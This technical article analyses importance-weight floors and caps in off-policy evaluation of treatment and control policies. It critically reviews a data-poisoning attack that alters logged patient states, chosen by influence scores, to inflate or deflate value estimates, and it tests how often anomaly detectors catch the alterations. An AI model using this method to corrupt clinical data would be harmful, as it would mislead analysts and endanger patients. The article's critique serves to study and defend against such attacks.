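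The sum can also grow large when no behaviour probability is near the floor. In the earlier example with 20 ratios of 2, each step adds only 0.3 to the sum, and a floor of 0.01 changes nothing.

Huge weights are rare when the behaviour probabilities are correct. The floored weights then have a mean of at most 1, so the probability that a trajectory has a weight of a million or more is at most one in a million. The chance that a log of 500 trajectories contains a weight of 1.98 million or more is at most 0.025%. An analyst who finds one in a log that small should first suspect that the behaviour probabilities are wrong.

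Estimated probabilities come with no such guarantee. Suppose the model wrongly assigns the floor probability to 1% of steps, independently of each other. An agreeing trajectory then has about a 0.33% chance of containing three or more such steps. With 234 agreeing trajectories, about 54% of logs would contain at least one with a weight near 2 million or higher. Independence is probably too optimistic an assumption, because a patient's condition changes slowly, and a model that misjudges an unusual patient at one step is likely to misjudge the same patient at the next. Someone who can alter the data can also cause such errors deliberately.

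### A higher floor is no way out

To keep the weight of a trajectory at or below 100, a floor on each step would have to satisfy (1/c)ᵀ ≤ 100.

| Steps | Floor needed on each step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.86 |

A floor of 0.86 would alter the ratio of nearly every decision in an intensive-care log, where clinicians choose among 25 dose combinations. Suppose the behaviour policy takes the action the evaluated policy requires half the time. Each ratio then averages 0.5/0.86 instead of 1, and over 30 steps the average weight falls to about one ten-millionth. The estimate would be practically zero for any policy with moderate returns.

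Even with a floor of 0.01, the bias accumulates over the steps. In the earlier example with rare contexts, the floor lowered the average weight of a single decision from 1 to 0.955. If a trajectory has 30 independent steps like that one, its average weight is 0.955³⁰, or about 0.25. If the only reward comes at the end, a policy with a true value of 1 then gets an average estimate of about 0.25.

The variance is still enormous with the floor. The second moment of the weight is 2.4 per step with the floor and 51.9 without it, which over 30 steps gives about 2.5 × 10¹¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹. The floor reduces the second moment by a factor of 10⁴⁰, but the analyst would still need some 25 trillion trajectories for a standard error of 0.1. The floor therefore removes three quarters of the value from the estimate without making it usable.

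The upper bound on the standard error grows in the same way. For one decision with a reward between 0 and 1, it was 10/√n. For T decisions with a return between 0 and 1, it is 10ᵀ/√n. With 500 trajectories, the bound is 0.45 for one step, 4.5 for two and 45 for three. Each additional step requires 100 times as many trajectories to keep the same bound.

### Which estimators are affected

Every estimator that multiplies step ratios has this gap, but its effect depends on the estimator. In IS, a single trajectory can contribute up to (1/c)ᵀ/n times its return to the estimate.

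Per-decision importance sampling (PDIS) multiplies the reward at step t by at most (1/c)ᵗ, so the timing of the errors matters. Three steps at the floor at the start of a tumour trajectory inflate nearly all its rewards about a million times. Three such steps at the end inflate only the last three rewards, by factors of about 100, 10,000 and a million. Discounting hardly helps. Under the earlier condition, PDIS avoids exponential growth if the largest step ratio times the discount factor γ is at most 1. A floor of 0.01 allows ratios of 100, so it guarantees this only if γ is at most 0.01, which would make a reward one step later count at most a hundredth as much.

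The doubly robust (DR) estimator applies the same weights to the errors of a reward model. A good model helps, but its errors would have to be very small to offset such large weights. If a trajectory has a weight of 1.98 million and the model is wrong by 0.001 at one step, that error alone shifts the average over 500 trajectories by about 4, when the true value may lie between 0 and 1.

The self-normalised estimators cannot return impossible values in this way, except for weighted doubly robust (WDR), whose estimate can still fall outside the possible range because of model errors. All of them, including WDR, can end up depending on a single trajectory, as WIS does in the table above.

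In a one-step problem (T = 1), the trajectory's weight is a single ratio, so a floor on the step's behaviour probability also bounds the whole weight. Most of the evidence on floors and caps so far comes from such problems, such as choosing an advert, an item on a website or a single treatment. It offers little information about the effect of a floor of 0.01 on a patient's stay with 18 decisions. Methods that only fit a model, or that use ratios of how often each policy visits a state, also avoid multiplying step ratios, but they have their own weaknesses.

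### Limiting the product

The obvious alternative is to cap the trajectory weight itself:

capped weight = min(ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T, M)

Capping the product of the ratios at M = 100 limits the sum of their base-10 logarithms to 2. The table compares this cap with a cap of 100 on each ratio.

| Step ratios | No cap | Cap on each ratio | Cap on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 1.026 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
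| 3 of 1,000 and 27 of 1.026 | 2 billion | 2 million | 100 |
| 20 of 2 | 1 million | 1 million | 100 |
| 1 of 1,000 and 1 of 0.005 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |

The last row can occur when the evaluation policy chooses at random. The two ratios nearly cancel, and the weight of 5 is harmless. Capping each ratio reduces the large one but not the small one, so it lowers a weight that needed no correction, while capping the product does not change the weight.

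The R package ltmle applies its floor to the product of the step probabilities. It estimates the average outcome if everyone followed a given sequence of treatments, using a method related to the doubly robust estimator. Its current manual page, R Documentation's *Longitudinal Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, describes the setting `gbounds` as bounds on "estimated cumulative probabilities", with a default lower bound of 0.01. These are the probabilities of having followed the sequence and remained in the study up to a given step. With this default, the package raises any smaller cumulative probability to 0.01, so the inverse of that probability never exceeds 100, however many steps there are.

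The bound in *ltmle sg*, a function based on earlier code by Gruber, has an older and less clear description, "lower bound on estimated probabilities for g-factors". The description omits the word "cumulative", so a reader could easily take the bound for a floor on each step. The default is 0, which means no floor. A study that reports "ltmle with a bound of 0.01" should therefore also name the version.

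Capping the product can discard almost all of the total weight when trajectories are long. If the behaviour policy agrees with a deterministic evaluation policy with probability p at each of T steps, a cap of M keeps a fraction M × pᵀ of the total weight, or all of it if M × pᵀ is 1 or more. In the tumour simulation, a cap of 100 keeps all of the weight at 30 steps but only 5% at 300 steps. With p = 0.5 and 20 steps, the same cap keeps 0.01%, and the IS estimate is close to zero.

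Capping does not change the WIS estimate in this special case, because all the nonzero weights are equal with or without the cap. When the weights differ, capping them changes the WIS estimate too.

A cap can't supply the missing data, but the loss is easy to see in the ltmle output, which lists the cumulative probabilities before and after bounding. An analyst can count how many were below 0.01. According to the manual, a small unbounded value may indicate a problem with overlap even if the package did not use it in its final updating step.

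### The case for a cumulative cap

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) makes the most detailed argument for capping the product. Its method, Dejavu, tests whether a control policy trained in a simulator is safe enough to run in the real system. The real system already runs a safe policy, which serves as the behaviour policy. Dejavu uses trajectories from this policy to estimate the expected cost of the new one, where a cost might be one unit for each moment a robot spends in a hazardous area. It approves the new policy only if an upper confidence bound on the expected cost is below a set limit.

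The estimator is PDIS with a cap on the weight at each step. Write kₜ for the cost at step t and wₜ for the product of the first t step ratios. Each trajectory then contributes

X = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ × min(wₜ, M) × kₜ

The cap is necessary because the confidence bound applies only to quantities with a known range. If no cost exceeds k_max, then X is at most M × k_max × (1 + γ + γ² + …), whatever the ratios are.

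In this application the cap errs in the dangerous direction. It can only lower the estimated cost, so an unsafe policy may look safe. Tangri and Calliess assume that the cap never takes effect, and they bound the bias in case it does. The unmodified weights average 1 at every step. They call the average of the capped weights at step t the *retained mass* and show that

0 ≤ true cost − average estimate ≤ k_max × Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ × (1 − retained mass at step t)

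Both costs here cover only the recorded steps. If γ = 0.99, each step's cost is between 0 and 1, and the retained mass is 0.96 at every step of a long trajectory, then the estimate is too low by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 100.

The retained mass plays the same role here as the average floored weight does for a single decision. An analyst can estimate it from the log only if they know the true behaviour probabilities. Tangri and Calliess know them because both policies are computer programs, but a hospital analyst does not.

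### What goes wrong with a cap on each step

An appendix to the paper considers instead capping every ratio at some value U before multiplying. The largest possible value of X then contains terms that grow like (Uγ)ᵗ. This maximum stays bounded for long trajectories only if U is below 1/γ, which is about 1.01 for γ = 0.99. Dejavu needs more data as the range of X grows, so Tangri and Calliess rule out any higher cap.

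Such a low cap introduces a large bias. If U = 1, no cost in the log counts more than once, so the estimate is on average no higher than the behaviour policy's expected cost. Suppose the behaviour policy has an expected cost of 10, the new policy has 30, and the limit is 20. The estimate for the new policy then averages 10 or less. More trajectories reduce the variance of this estimate but not its bias, so with enough data the new policy passes the test even though its expected cost exceeds the limit by half.

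For U between 1 and 1/γ, the bias is at least

true cost − U × (the behaviour policy's cost, calculated with discount factor Uγ)

which again does not depend on the amount of data.

The low cap does so much damage because it cuts off ordinary variation in the step ratio. Suppose two policies differ slightly, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.001. The natural logarithm of the step ratio then has a mean of −0.001 and a standard deviation of about 0.045. A cap of 1.01 cuts off every logarithm above 0.01, which is less than a quarter of a standard deviation above the mean. If the logarithms are normally distributed, the cap affects about 40% of steps. Later ratios below 1 then multiply a weight that is already too small. A cap on the product lets high and low ratios offset each other first, and takes effect only when the running product is too large.

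The table shows the average weight that remains in this example if the divergence is 0.001 at every step. The per-step cap is 1.01, and the cap on the product is 1.65 (natural logarithm 0.5).

| Steps | Cap on each ratio | Cap on the product |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 100% |
| 100 | 26% | 96% |
| 300 | 2% | 85% |

The comparison in the appendix is somewhat one-sided, because a fixed cap on the product, when it takes effect, also leaves a bias that more data cannot remove. Its real advantages are that the bias is zero if the weights stay below the cap, and that the retained mass limits the size of the bias. Tangri and Calliess also keep the policies close together during training, which makes large weights rare. In their tests on two simulated robot tasks and a grid world, Dejavu met its safety guarantee and earned more reward than the other safe methods. None of the three policy-improvement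 methods they compared it with was Dejavu with a per-step cap, so the tests do not measure how much the choice of cap contributed.

The appendix does not discuss a floor of 0.01, but its formulas still apply. For a deterministic policy, this floor caps each step's ratio at 100, and the lower bound on the bias is then so far below zero that it is uninformative. The range of X is close to 10⁶⁰ for 30 steps. A per-step limit can be so low that it hides what the new policy does differently, or so high that the product is practically unlimited, and for long trajectories the range between these extremes is narrow.

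### Why some learning methods cap each step anyway

Tangri and Calliess name two well-known methods that cap each step's weight at 1: Retrace (Munos et al., 2016) and V-trace (Espeholt et al., 2018). Both learn a value function, which predicts future returns, from another policy's data. A cap of 1 keeps the product of the weights at or below 1 for any number of steps. That cap would be a poor choice for importance sampling, but these methods use the weights for a different purpose.

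Retrace multiplies its capped weights by the errors of the current predictions, not by the rewards. The DR estimator uses the same errors δ.

If the predictions are right and the state is Markov, δ averages zero after every state and action. Its product with a weight that depends only on earlier events and the current action also averages zero, so correct predictions stay correct under any cap. If the predictions are wrong, the method corrects them repeatedly, and a later round can make up for what the cap removed in an earlier one.

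Capping the ratio at each step to 1 stops the trajectory weight from growing, but it can bias the estimate. Suppose the behaviour policy picks A or B with equal probability at each of two steps, and the evaluation policy always picks A. The reward is 1 after two A's and 0 otherwise, so the evaluation policy is worth 1. A quarter of the trajectories have two A's. The ratio at each of their steps is 2, so their weight should be 4. The cap reduces that weight to 1, and the importance sampling estimate then averages 0.25, however many trajectories are logged.

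Retrace starts with all predictions at zero. In the first round, its prediction for A at the second step rises to 1, and its prediction for A at the first step rises to 0.5, because half the trajectories that start with A go on to earn the reward. In the second round, the state after the first A has a predicted value of 1, so the prediction for the first step rises to 1. The cap adds one round but causes no lasting bias.

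V-trace learns the value of states rather than of actions, so it has to weight the current action as well. Capping that weight makes the method converge on the value of a policy between the behaviour policy and the evaluation policy. Suppose there are two actions, and the behaviour policy takes A with probability 0.2 while the evaluation policy takes it with probability 0.8. With a cap of 1, V-trace converges on the value of a policy that takes each action half the time. V-trace also caps the ratios of earlier steps, but those caps affect only the speed of learning.

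The objection that a cap of 1 hides added costs therefore holds for importance sampling but not for Retrace. Retrace, however, assumes that the state is Markov and needs enough data on every relevant action to correct its predictions. The DR estimator uses the same errors as Retrace but makes only one round of corrections, so whatever the cap removes stays missing.

### Tokens and whole texts

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning face the same choice, with a token (a word or piece of a word) as the step. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) studies ratios for single tokens. One program often writes the training texts while another computes the updates, and the two give slightly different probabilities even with identical model weights. In one comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, the ratio differed from 1 by more than 0.05 for 11.5%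 of tokens. In a simplified calculation, ignoring the ratios biased the gradient (the direction in which training changes the model) by about 3.1%, and using ratios clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2 reduced the bias to 0.05%. These results are for one token, with the preceding text taken as given. To correct for the whole text, a developer would have to multiply the ratios. If 100 tokens each have a ratio of 1.05, the product is about 132, although every ratio is well within the clipping range. Token-level methods avoid this explosion by not forming the product, but they don't correct for any difference in how likely the two programs were to write the preceding text.

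### One sentence and one formula

The two kinds of cap are easy to confuse, even within a single paper. Pickard, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *EHR-MPC*, trained a model on the records of 36,930 intensive-care patients from eight hospitals and used it to plan treatments for sepsis. They evaluated the resulting policy with a self-normalised form of per-decision importance sampling, using behaviour probabilities from logistic regression. They write that they clip "cumulative weights" at 10. Their formula, however, is

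wₜ = min(ρ₁, 10) × min(ρ₂, 10) × … × min(ρₜ, 10)

which caps each ratio and allows a weight of 100 after two decisions and 1,000 after three.

The difference could matter a great deal because the estimator divides by the sum of the weights over all patients and steps. Suppose one patient has a ratio of 10 at each of three decisions, and 1,000 others have a ratio of 1 throughout. The unusual patient has 1% of the total weight if the product is capped at 10, but 27% under the formula as printed.

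Pickard and colleagues estimate that both their planner and a standard reinforcement-learning policy would do better than the clinicians did. They warn that such estimates are highly variable when a policy departs from what clinicians do, and they also rely on simulations. The published estimates alone don't show whether the error is in the sentence or in the formula. The largest weight in the calculation might, because a weight above 10 would mean that the cap applied to single steps.

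## How altered data can push estimated probabilities to the floor

A floor of 0.01 on each step allows enormous trajectory weights, but these are very rare if the behaviour probabilities are correct. They become likely when the fitted probabilities are wrong at several steps of the same trajectory. In work first presented in 2022, Lobo and colleagues studied whether someone could cause such errors on purpose. In *data poisoning*, an attacker changes a small part of the data so that an analyst's estimates are wrong in a chosen direction.

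### The argument

Lobo and colleagues set a floor of 0.01 on the fitted behaviour probabilities, which they call "standard practice in RL". They then note that an attacker can still make the weights very large. Their argument has five steps:

1. The weights use behaviour probabilities that the analyst has fitted to the log.
2. The fit depends on the recorded states, which someone may be able to alter.
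3. The floor keeps each single probability at or above 0.01.
4. The trajectory weight divides by the product of these probabilities, which can still be as small as 0.01ᵀ.
5. An attacker who brings many probabilities close to 0.01 can therefore make the weight enormous.

Changing a recorded state can lower an estimated probability. Suppose the analyst estimates probabilities by counting, and the log has a state in which clinicians gave treatment B all 99 times. The evaluation policy would give A there. If someone edits a record of treatment A so that it appears to come from this state, the estimated probability of A becomes 1/100 and the step ratio becomes 100. Three such edits in one trajectory can multiply its weight by nearly a million.

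Lobo and colleagues use logistic regression, so each altered state shifts the model's coefficients and changes the probabilities at unaltered steps too. If 100 fitted probabilities in a trajectory each fall by only 5%, the trajectory's weight grows about 170-fold, even if none of them is near 0.01.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

The attacker in this model knows the log, the evaluation policy, the discount factor and the analyst's method of fitting the probabilities. Lobo and colleagues consider this realistic in healthcare, where researchers often publish models so that others can check them. But the attacker must also be able to change the log before the analyst uses it, and publishing a model does not give them that access.

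Two limits keep the changes inconspicuous. The attacker may alter at most a share α of the n logged steps, and may move each altered state by at most a distance ε. Write X for the recorded states, X′ for the altered ones, θ(X) for the parameters fitted to X, and v(θ, X) for the resulting value estimate. To push the estimate up, the attacker solves

maximise v(θ(X′), X′) − v(θ(X), X)

where θ(X′) gives the best fit to X′, ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every step i, and at most αn steps differ

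To push the estimate down, the attacker maximises the negative of the same difference. This is a two-level optimisation problem because each candidate X′ requires solving a second problem, the fit. Solving it exactly is infeasible because there are too many possible sets of steps to alter.

Lobo and colleagues approximate the solution with *influence scores*, a tool from robust statistics. The score of a step is the rate at which the estimate changes when its recorded state changes:

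influence of step i = ∂v/∂xᵢ + (∂v/∂θ) × (∂θ/∂xᵢ)

The first term is the effect of moving xᵢ with the fitted model held constant. The second is the effect through the fit, because moving xᵢ changes θ, which affects the probabilities at every step. For small changes, the total effect is roughly the sum of each step's score times its shift. This shows which steps matter most without refitting the model for every possible alteration.

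The approximation may miss the most damaging changes, so such an attacker could cause errors at least as large as those Lobo and colleagues report. It also handles the floor of 0.01 poorly. Lowering a fitted probability that is already below the floor has no effect, so that probability contributes nothing to the score.

The first term includes a change that comes from the evaluation policy rather than the behaviour policy. The evaluation policy's action also depends on the recorded state, so altering the state can change the numerator of the step ratio. For a deterministic evaluation policy, a small shift in the state can switch the recommended action and turn a ratio of about 1 into 0. Lobo and colleagues smooth the policy very slightly so that they can calculate derivatives, but the effect is nearly the same.

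### Wrong probabilities without an attacker

Fitted probabilities can distort an estimate even when the data is unaltered. A model is *calibrated* if actions it gives a 20% probability occur in about 20% of cases. Importance sampling needs calibrated probabilities, and a model that usually predicts the right action may still be poorly calibrated.

Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, first tested the effect of errors in estimated behaviour probabilities in a simulation where an agent moves across a map for 15 steps. They fitted models of varying quality to the behaviour policy and compared the resulting weighted importance sampling (WIS) estimates with those from the true probabilities. An average error of 0.06 in the probabilities could change the estimate by more than 50%.

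A small error in the estimated probabilities can greatly distort the weights because the error is multiplied over steps. Suppose two trajectories have a true probability of 0.5 at each of 15 steps, but the model estimates 0.44 for one and 0.56 for the other. Their weights should be equal, but the first gets about 37 times the weight of the second. WIS cannot correct this, because dividing by the sum of the weights removes only errors that all trajectories share.

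Raghu and colleagues then fitted four kinds of model to the records of sepsis patients, with 25 possible dose combinations at each step. They compared each model's probabilities with the actual choices for the most similar patients in a separate set of records. The table shows the average total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that must move between actions to make the two distributions equal. Severity is an organ failure score.

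| Severity | Nearest neighbours | Neural network | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 5–9 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 10–13 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 14–23 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The fits are worst for the sickest patients, for whom there are fewer records. Neural networks also tended to be overconfident, which is especially harmful here because they then give tiny probabilities to actions that clinicians sometimes take. The comparison favours the nearest-neighbour model, since the reference distributions also come from nearest neighbours.

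In their second test, which avoids this problem, Raghu and colleagues divided the patients into two groups. They used one group's records to estimate the value of the other group's treatment, then checked the estimate against that group's actual returns. With a self-normalised estimator, nearest neighbours gave a mean squared error of 2.48 when the groups were random, compared with 4.04 for the neural network. When the groups differed in their use of vasopressors, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65. With a weighted doubly robust (WDR) estimator, the choice between nearest neighbours and the neural network made almost no difference, because the model of returns dominated the estimate.

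These results support the claim that fitted probabilities are a weak point, and they make the attack more plausible because an attacker only has to worsen existing errors. *A Distributionally-Robust Framework for Nuisance in Causal Effect Estimation* (Tanimoto, 2025) separates wrong probabilities from extreme weights and develops a different countermeasure for each. Putting a floor on the probabilities mainly addresses extreme weights.

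### When the log records the probabilities

If the log contains the true behaviour probabilities, as on many websites, they don't need to be estimated, so the first step of the argument fails. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) treats these probabilities as something a company can choose in advance so that the log later gives accurate off-policy estimates.

Recorded probabilities prevent the attack through the fitted model, but someone who can alter the states may still be able to inflate the weights through the numerator. In the tumour simulation, the action that the evaluation policy would never choose has a behaviour probability of 0.025 and should get a ratio of 0. If an attacker alters the recorded state so that the evaluation policy would choose this action, the ratio becomes 1/0.025 = 40. Three such steps in one trajectory give a weight of about 64,000, and a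 floor of 0.01 has no effect because 0.025 is above it.

### How many steps can reach the floor

Lobo and colleagues write that the attacker would bring the probabilities of "as many points as possible" close to the floor. They do not say how many that could be, but their fitting method, *maximum likelihood*, limits the number. It chooses the parameters that minimise the average of −log b̂ over the logged actions, where b̂ is the fitted probability.

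If all coefficients are zero, the model gives each of the |A| available actions the same probability, 1/|A|. The average is then log |A|. The fitted model minimises this average, so it can never do worse than uniform guessing:

average of −log b̂ ≤ log |A|

A step whose fitted probability is c or less adds at least log(1/c) to the sum, and no step adds less than zero. It follows that

share of steps at the floor ≤ log |A| / log(1/c)

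| Actions | Largest share of steps at a floor of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 25 | 70% |

The limit holds however the attacker alters the states, because the analyst fits the model to the altered data. It also holds with the penalty on large coefficients that Lobo and colleagues use, since coefficients of zero incur no penalty. It does not hold if the analyst fits the model on one part of the log and calculates the weights on another.

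An attacker cannot push most probabilities to the floor when there are only two actions, but this gives little protection. In the tumour log, 15% of the 15,000 steps is about 2,250, which would allow four steps at the floor in each of the 500 trajectories. Three are enough to multiply a weight nearly a million times. The attacker could instead concentrate the 2,250 steps in 75 trajectories, filling each from beginning to end and giving it a weight of 10⁶⁰.

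Far fewer steps can be at the floor when the estimated probabilities fit the data well. If the analyst estimates them by counting, an action has an estimated probability of 0.01 or less only if it makes up at most 1% of the records in its state. With two actions, at most 1% of all steps can then be at the floor, or 150 in the tumour log. That is still enough for three in each of 50 trajectories. A poorly fitting logistic regression can put more than 1% of steps at the floor, but not 15%.

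### The experiments

Lobo and colleagues tested the attack on five simulated tasks. Two of them, the tumour simulation and one of HIV treatment, are medical. The other three are Cartpole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart; Mountain Car, where it drives a car up a hill; and Gridworld, where it moves across a plane and earns more the further it gets.

The evaluation policies were deterministic. The behaviour policies followed them but chose actions at random 10% of the time in the HIV task and 5% of the time in the others. The attacks altered only the recorded states, not the actions or rewards.

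The table's fifth column gives the expected number of trajectories that agree with the evaluation policy at every step, calculated as in the tumour example and assuming that all trajectories run to full length. The appendix lists no settings under the name Cartpole, but it has two tables headed "Cancer", and the second probably gives the Cartpole settings.

| Task | Actions | Trajectories | Steps | Agree throughout | Direction of attack |
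|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 2 | 500 | 30 | 234 | up |
| HIV | 4 | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | down |
| Gridworld | 2 | 500 | 50 | 141 | down |
| Cartpole (probable settings) | 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | up |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 250 | 150 | 1.5 | up |

They attacked WIS, WDR, per-decision importance sampling (PDIS), its self-normalised form (CPDIS), and Bellman residual minimisation (BRM). BRM fits a model of future returns and uses no importance weights.

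The next table shows how much the attack changed each estimate, as a percentage of the estimate from the unaltered data. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average of the middle half of the runs.

| Estimator | Cancer | HIV | Gridworld | Cartpole | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRM | 0.85–0.97 | 343–441 | 94.8–98.4 | 0.0 | 0.05–0.07 |
| WIS | 0.69 | 0.0–0.1 | 0.0 | 0.02–0.05 | 100 |
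| PDIS | 8.95–10.69 | 1.4–2.42 | 97.2–98.3 | 4.46–40.8 billion | 98.4–99.6 |
| CPDIS | 0.48–0.58 | 0.09–0.24 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.4–98.7 |
| WDR | 3.36–3.72 | 140–893 | 25.5–27.3 | 0.0 | 0.02–0.03 |

Lobo and colleagues conclude that BRM, PDIS and WDR are generally less robust than WIS and CPDIS. The WIS estimate changed by less than 1% in four of the five tasks.

The attack depends on choosing the changes well. Random changes of the same size had no significant effect, and neither did changes that made the fitted model worse without targeting the value estimate. In the Cancer and HIV tasks, well-chosen changes to randomly selected steps did almost as much damage as changes to the steps with the highest scores, perhaps because the scores were similar for all steps.

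### Did the weights grow or vanish?

Pushing estimated behaviour probabilities to the floor should make importance weights grow, but most of the large errors have other causes. In their introduction, Lobo and colleagues highlight an error of more than 340% in the HIV task. This figure matches the result for BRM, which uses no weights and so cannot be affected by a floor on behaviour probabilities. The PDIS estimate in the same task changed by only 1.4% to 2.4%, although they name HIV and Cartpole as cases where the attack strongly affected the importance weights.

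The errors of nearly 100% probably reflect importance weights that shrank almost to zero. All rewards in Gridworld are positive, so the PDIS estimate cannot fall below zero. Because the attack pushed the estimate down, the error could not exceed 100%, and the measured error of about 97% means that the estimate fell almost to zero.

Changes in the fitted probabilities can hardly explain such a fall. No probability can exceed 1, so the ratio for a recommended action is always at least 1. If the original probabilities were close to the true 0.975, the original weights were at most about 3.5, and raising every probability to 1 would lower the estimate by at most 72%. The rest of the fall must come from the numerators, which a floor does not affect. They change at altered states where the evaluation policy would choose a different action.

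Mountain Car shows a similar pattern. Lobo and colleagues do not give the rewards, but in the usual version of this task every step has a reward of −1 until the car reaches the top. With those rewards, all returns are negative, so an upward attack that changes the estimate by 100% moves it to zero. The PDIS estimate reaches zero when the weights vanish. The WIS estimate should never reach zero, because a weighted average of negative returns is negative. A likely explanation is that all the weights became so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and the program returned zero instead of dividing by zero. WIS had very little data even before the attack, because only one or two trajectories were expected to match the policy throughout.

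That leaves Cartpole as the only clear case of exploding weights. Its PDIS estimate grew by a factor of between 45 million and 408 million, which could not have happened if the trajectory weights had stayed moderate. But this does not show that the fitted probabilities were near the floor.

Suppose each step earns one point, the discount factor is 0.98, and the original probabilities were correct. If the estimated probabilities were at the floor for the first five steps of just three of the 1,000 trajectories, or 15 of 100,000 logged steps, the error would be about 8 billion per cent, which is within the reported range. A general loss of accuracy in the model would produce about the same error, with no probability near 0.01, if the fitted probability of the recommended action were 0.78 instead of 0.975 at every step.

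Repeating the attack with a different floor would distinguish the two cases. Raising the floor to 0.1 would reduce the weights in the first by a factor of 100,000 and leave those in the second unchanged. Lobo and colleagues used 0.01 throughout and did not report how many probabilities reached it, so their experiment does not show that the attack worked by bringing probabilities close to the floor. It does show that a floor of 0.01 did not prevent an enormous error in Cartpole.

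The small errors of WIS and CPDIS in Cartpole are also weak evidence. If every step earns one point and all trajectories have the same length, all returns are equal, so the weights do not affect their weighted average.

### More random behaviour

Lobo and colleagues also varied the share of random choices in the behaviour policy in the HIV task. They expected the estimates to become more vulnerable as this share rose, because more random choices make the logged actions less like those of the evaluation policy.

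| Random choices | BRM | WIS | PDIS | CPDIS | WDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 334% | 0.006% | 1.61% | 0.22% | 118% |
| 25% | 427% | 0.0% | 2.59% | 0.06% | 1,489% |

The errors of BRM, PDIS and WDR grew as expected, while those of WIS and CPDIS became even smaller. WIS is still unreliable on such data. With 5% random choices, about 148 of the 1,000 trajectories should agree with the evaluation policy at all 50 steps. With 25%, the expected number is 0.03, so most such logs contain none. The WIS estimate then depends on trajectories that depart from the policy and have almost no weight. The attack failed to change this estimate, but the estimate provides little information about the policy's value with or without the attack.

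All the errors in these experiments measure how much the attack changed the estimate, not how far the estimate is from the policy's true value, so an estimator with a small error can still be inaccurate.

### How small were the changes?

The paper is inconsistent about how much of the data the attacks altered. The introduction refers to 3% to 5% of the states. According to the discussion of the results, altering 0.05% was enough to cause a significant error, but the smallest nonzero share in that experiment was 2%. The results for all five tasks are labelled α = 1.0, which means every step by the paper's definition. The version in the conference proceedings has the same three figures.

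The intended share was probably 5%. The HIV test with 5% random choices altered 5% of the steps and gave errors of 334% for BRM and 1.61% for PDIS, close to the main results for that task. The paper also mentions five datasets per task in one place and ten in another.

In their main results, Lobo and colleagues let the attacker change each altered state by up to 0.5σ, where σ is the typical distance between two states in the log. This can be a large change to a single measurement, because distance is the sum of the differences over all measurements and the attacker may put the whole change on one. If a state has four independent, normally distributed measurements with equal spread, 0.5σ is about 2.4 standard deviations of one measurement. A change of that size in a patient's blood pressure could be noticeable.

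Lobo and colleagues tested whether two standard anomaly detection methods could find the 5% of steps that the attacks had altered. One, the isolation forest, flags records that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The other, the local outlier factor, flags records that lie in a sparser region than their neighbours.

| Task and estimator attacked | Isolation forest: altered steps flagged | Isolation forest: original steps flagged | Local outlier factor: altered steps flagged | Local outlier factor: original steps flagged |
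|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, WDR | 100% | 26% | 2% | 5% |
| Cancer, PDIS | 100% | 31% | 0% | 5% |
| HIV, WDR | 47% | 16% | 8% | 7% |
| HIV, PDIS | 17% | 17% | 32% | 7% |
| Gridworld, WDR | 100% | 90% | 1% | 7% |
| Gridworld, PDIS | 100% | 50% | 3% | 6% |

The isolation forest found all of the altered steps in the Cancer task, so the paper's conclusion that they are not easy to distinguish from the original ones is too pessimistic for that task. In the attack on WDR, the forest would flag the 750 altered steps and about 3,700 others out of 15,000, so about one in six flagged steps would be a real alteration. An analyst could check the flagged steps against the original charts.

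Deleting the flagged steps would not work. If a detector flags 26% of the original steps and these are scattered over the log, almost every 30-step trajectory contains at least one. In the attack on PDIS in the HIV task, the isolation forest did no better than chance, while the local outlier factor found about a third of the altered steps. The published results do not include a test on Cartpole, where the weights exploded.

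### Later work

No independent replication of these experiments seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest later study, *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (Kim, 2026), concerns a single treatment decision. The attacker adds plausible records instead of altering existing ones, and the analyst then refits the models and calculates a doubly robust estimate. Such an attack is realistic when hospitals or companies pool their data, because a contributor can add records without access to anyone else's.

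Kim simulated logs of 1,500 records with a true treatment effect of 0.5. Adding 15 chosen records lowered the estimate by a median of 0.113 when overlap was good, 0.413 when it was moderate and 1.761 when it was poor. With poor overlap, the typical attack made a helpful treatment look harmful. Adding random plausible records had almost no effect on average. Although the models had the correct form in all three cases, double robustness did not prevent the damage.

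In the same study, most of the effect of adding a single record came directly from that record's large weight rather than from its influence on the fitted models. A calculation that held the fitted models constant had a correlation of 0.990 with the actual change after refitting. Including the effect of refitting raised the correlation to 0.999 and reduced the prediction error by about 30%.

Refitting can weaken an attack. In Kim's introductory example, two added records would have turned a positive estimate negative if the models had stayed the same, but four were needed once the models were refitted. Repeating the single worst record also became less effective as the number of copies grew. When the number of added records equalled 5% of the original log, copies of one record moved the estimate by 0.247, compared with 0.507 for a varied set. Each copy probably raises the fitted probability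 of that treatment for similar patients, which lowers the weight of all the copies.

These findings qualify Lobo and colleagues' argument but do not refute it. With one decision, a small change in the fitted probabilities changes the weight only slightly. Over 100 decisions, the same change can multiply the weight many times over, so the effect through the fitted probabilities should matter more in long trajectories. Nobody seems to have measured the two effects separately in such trajectories.

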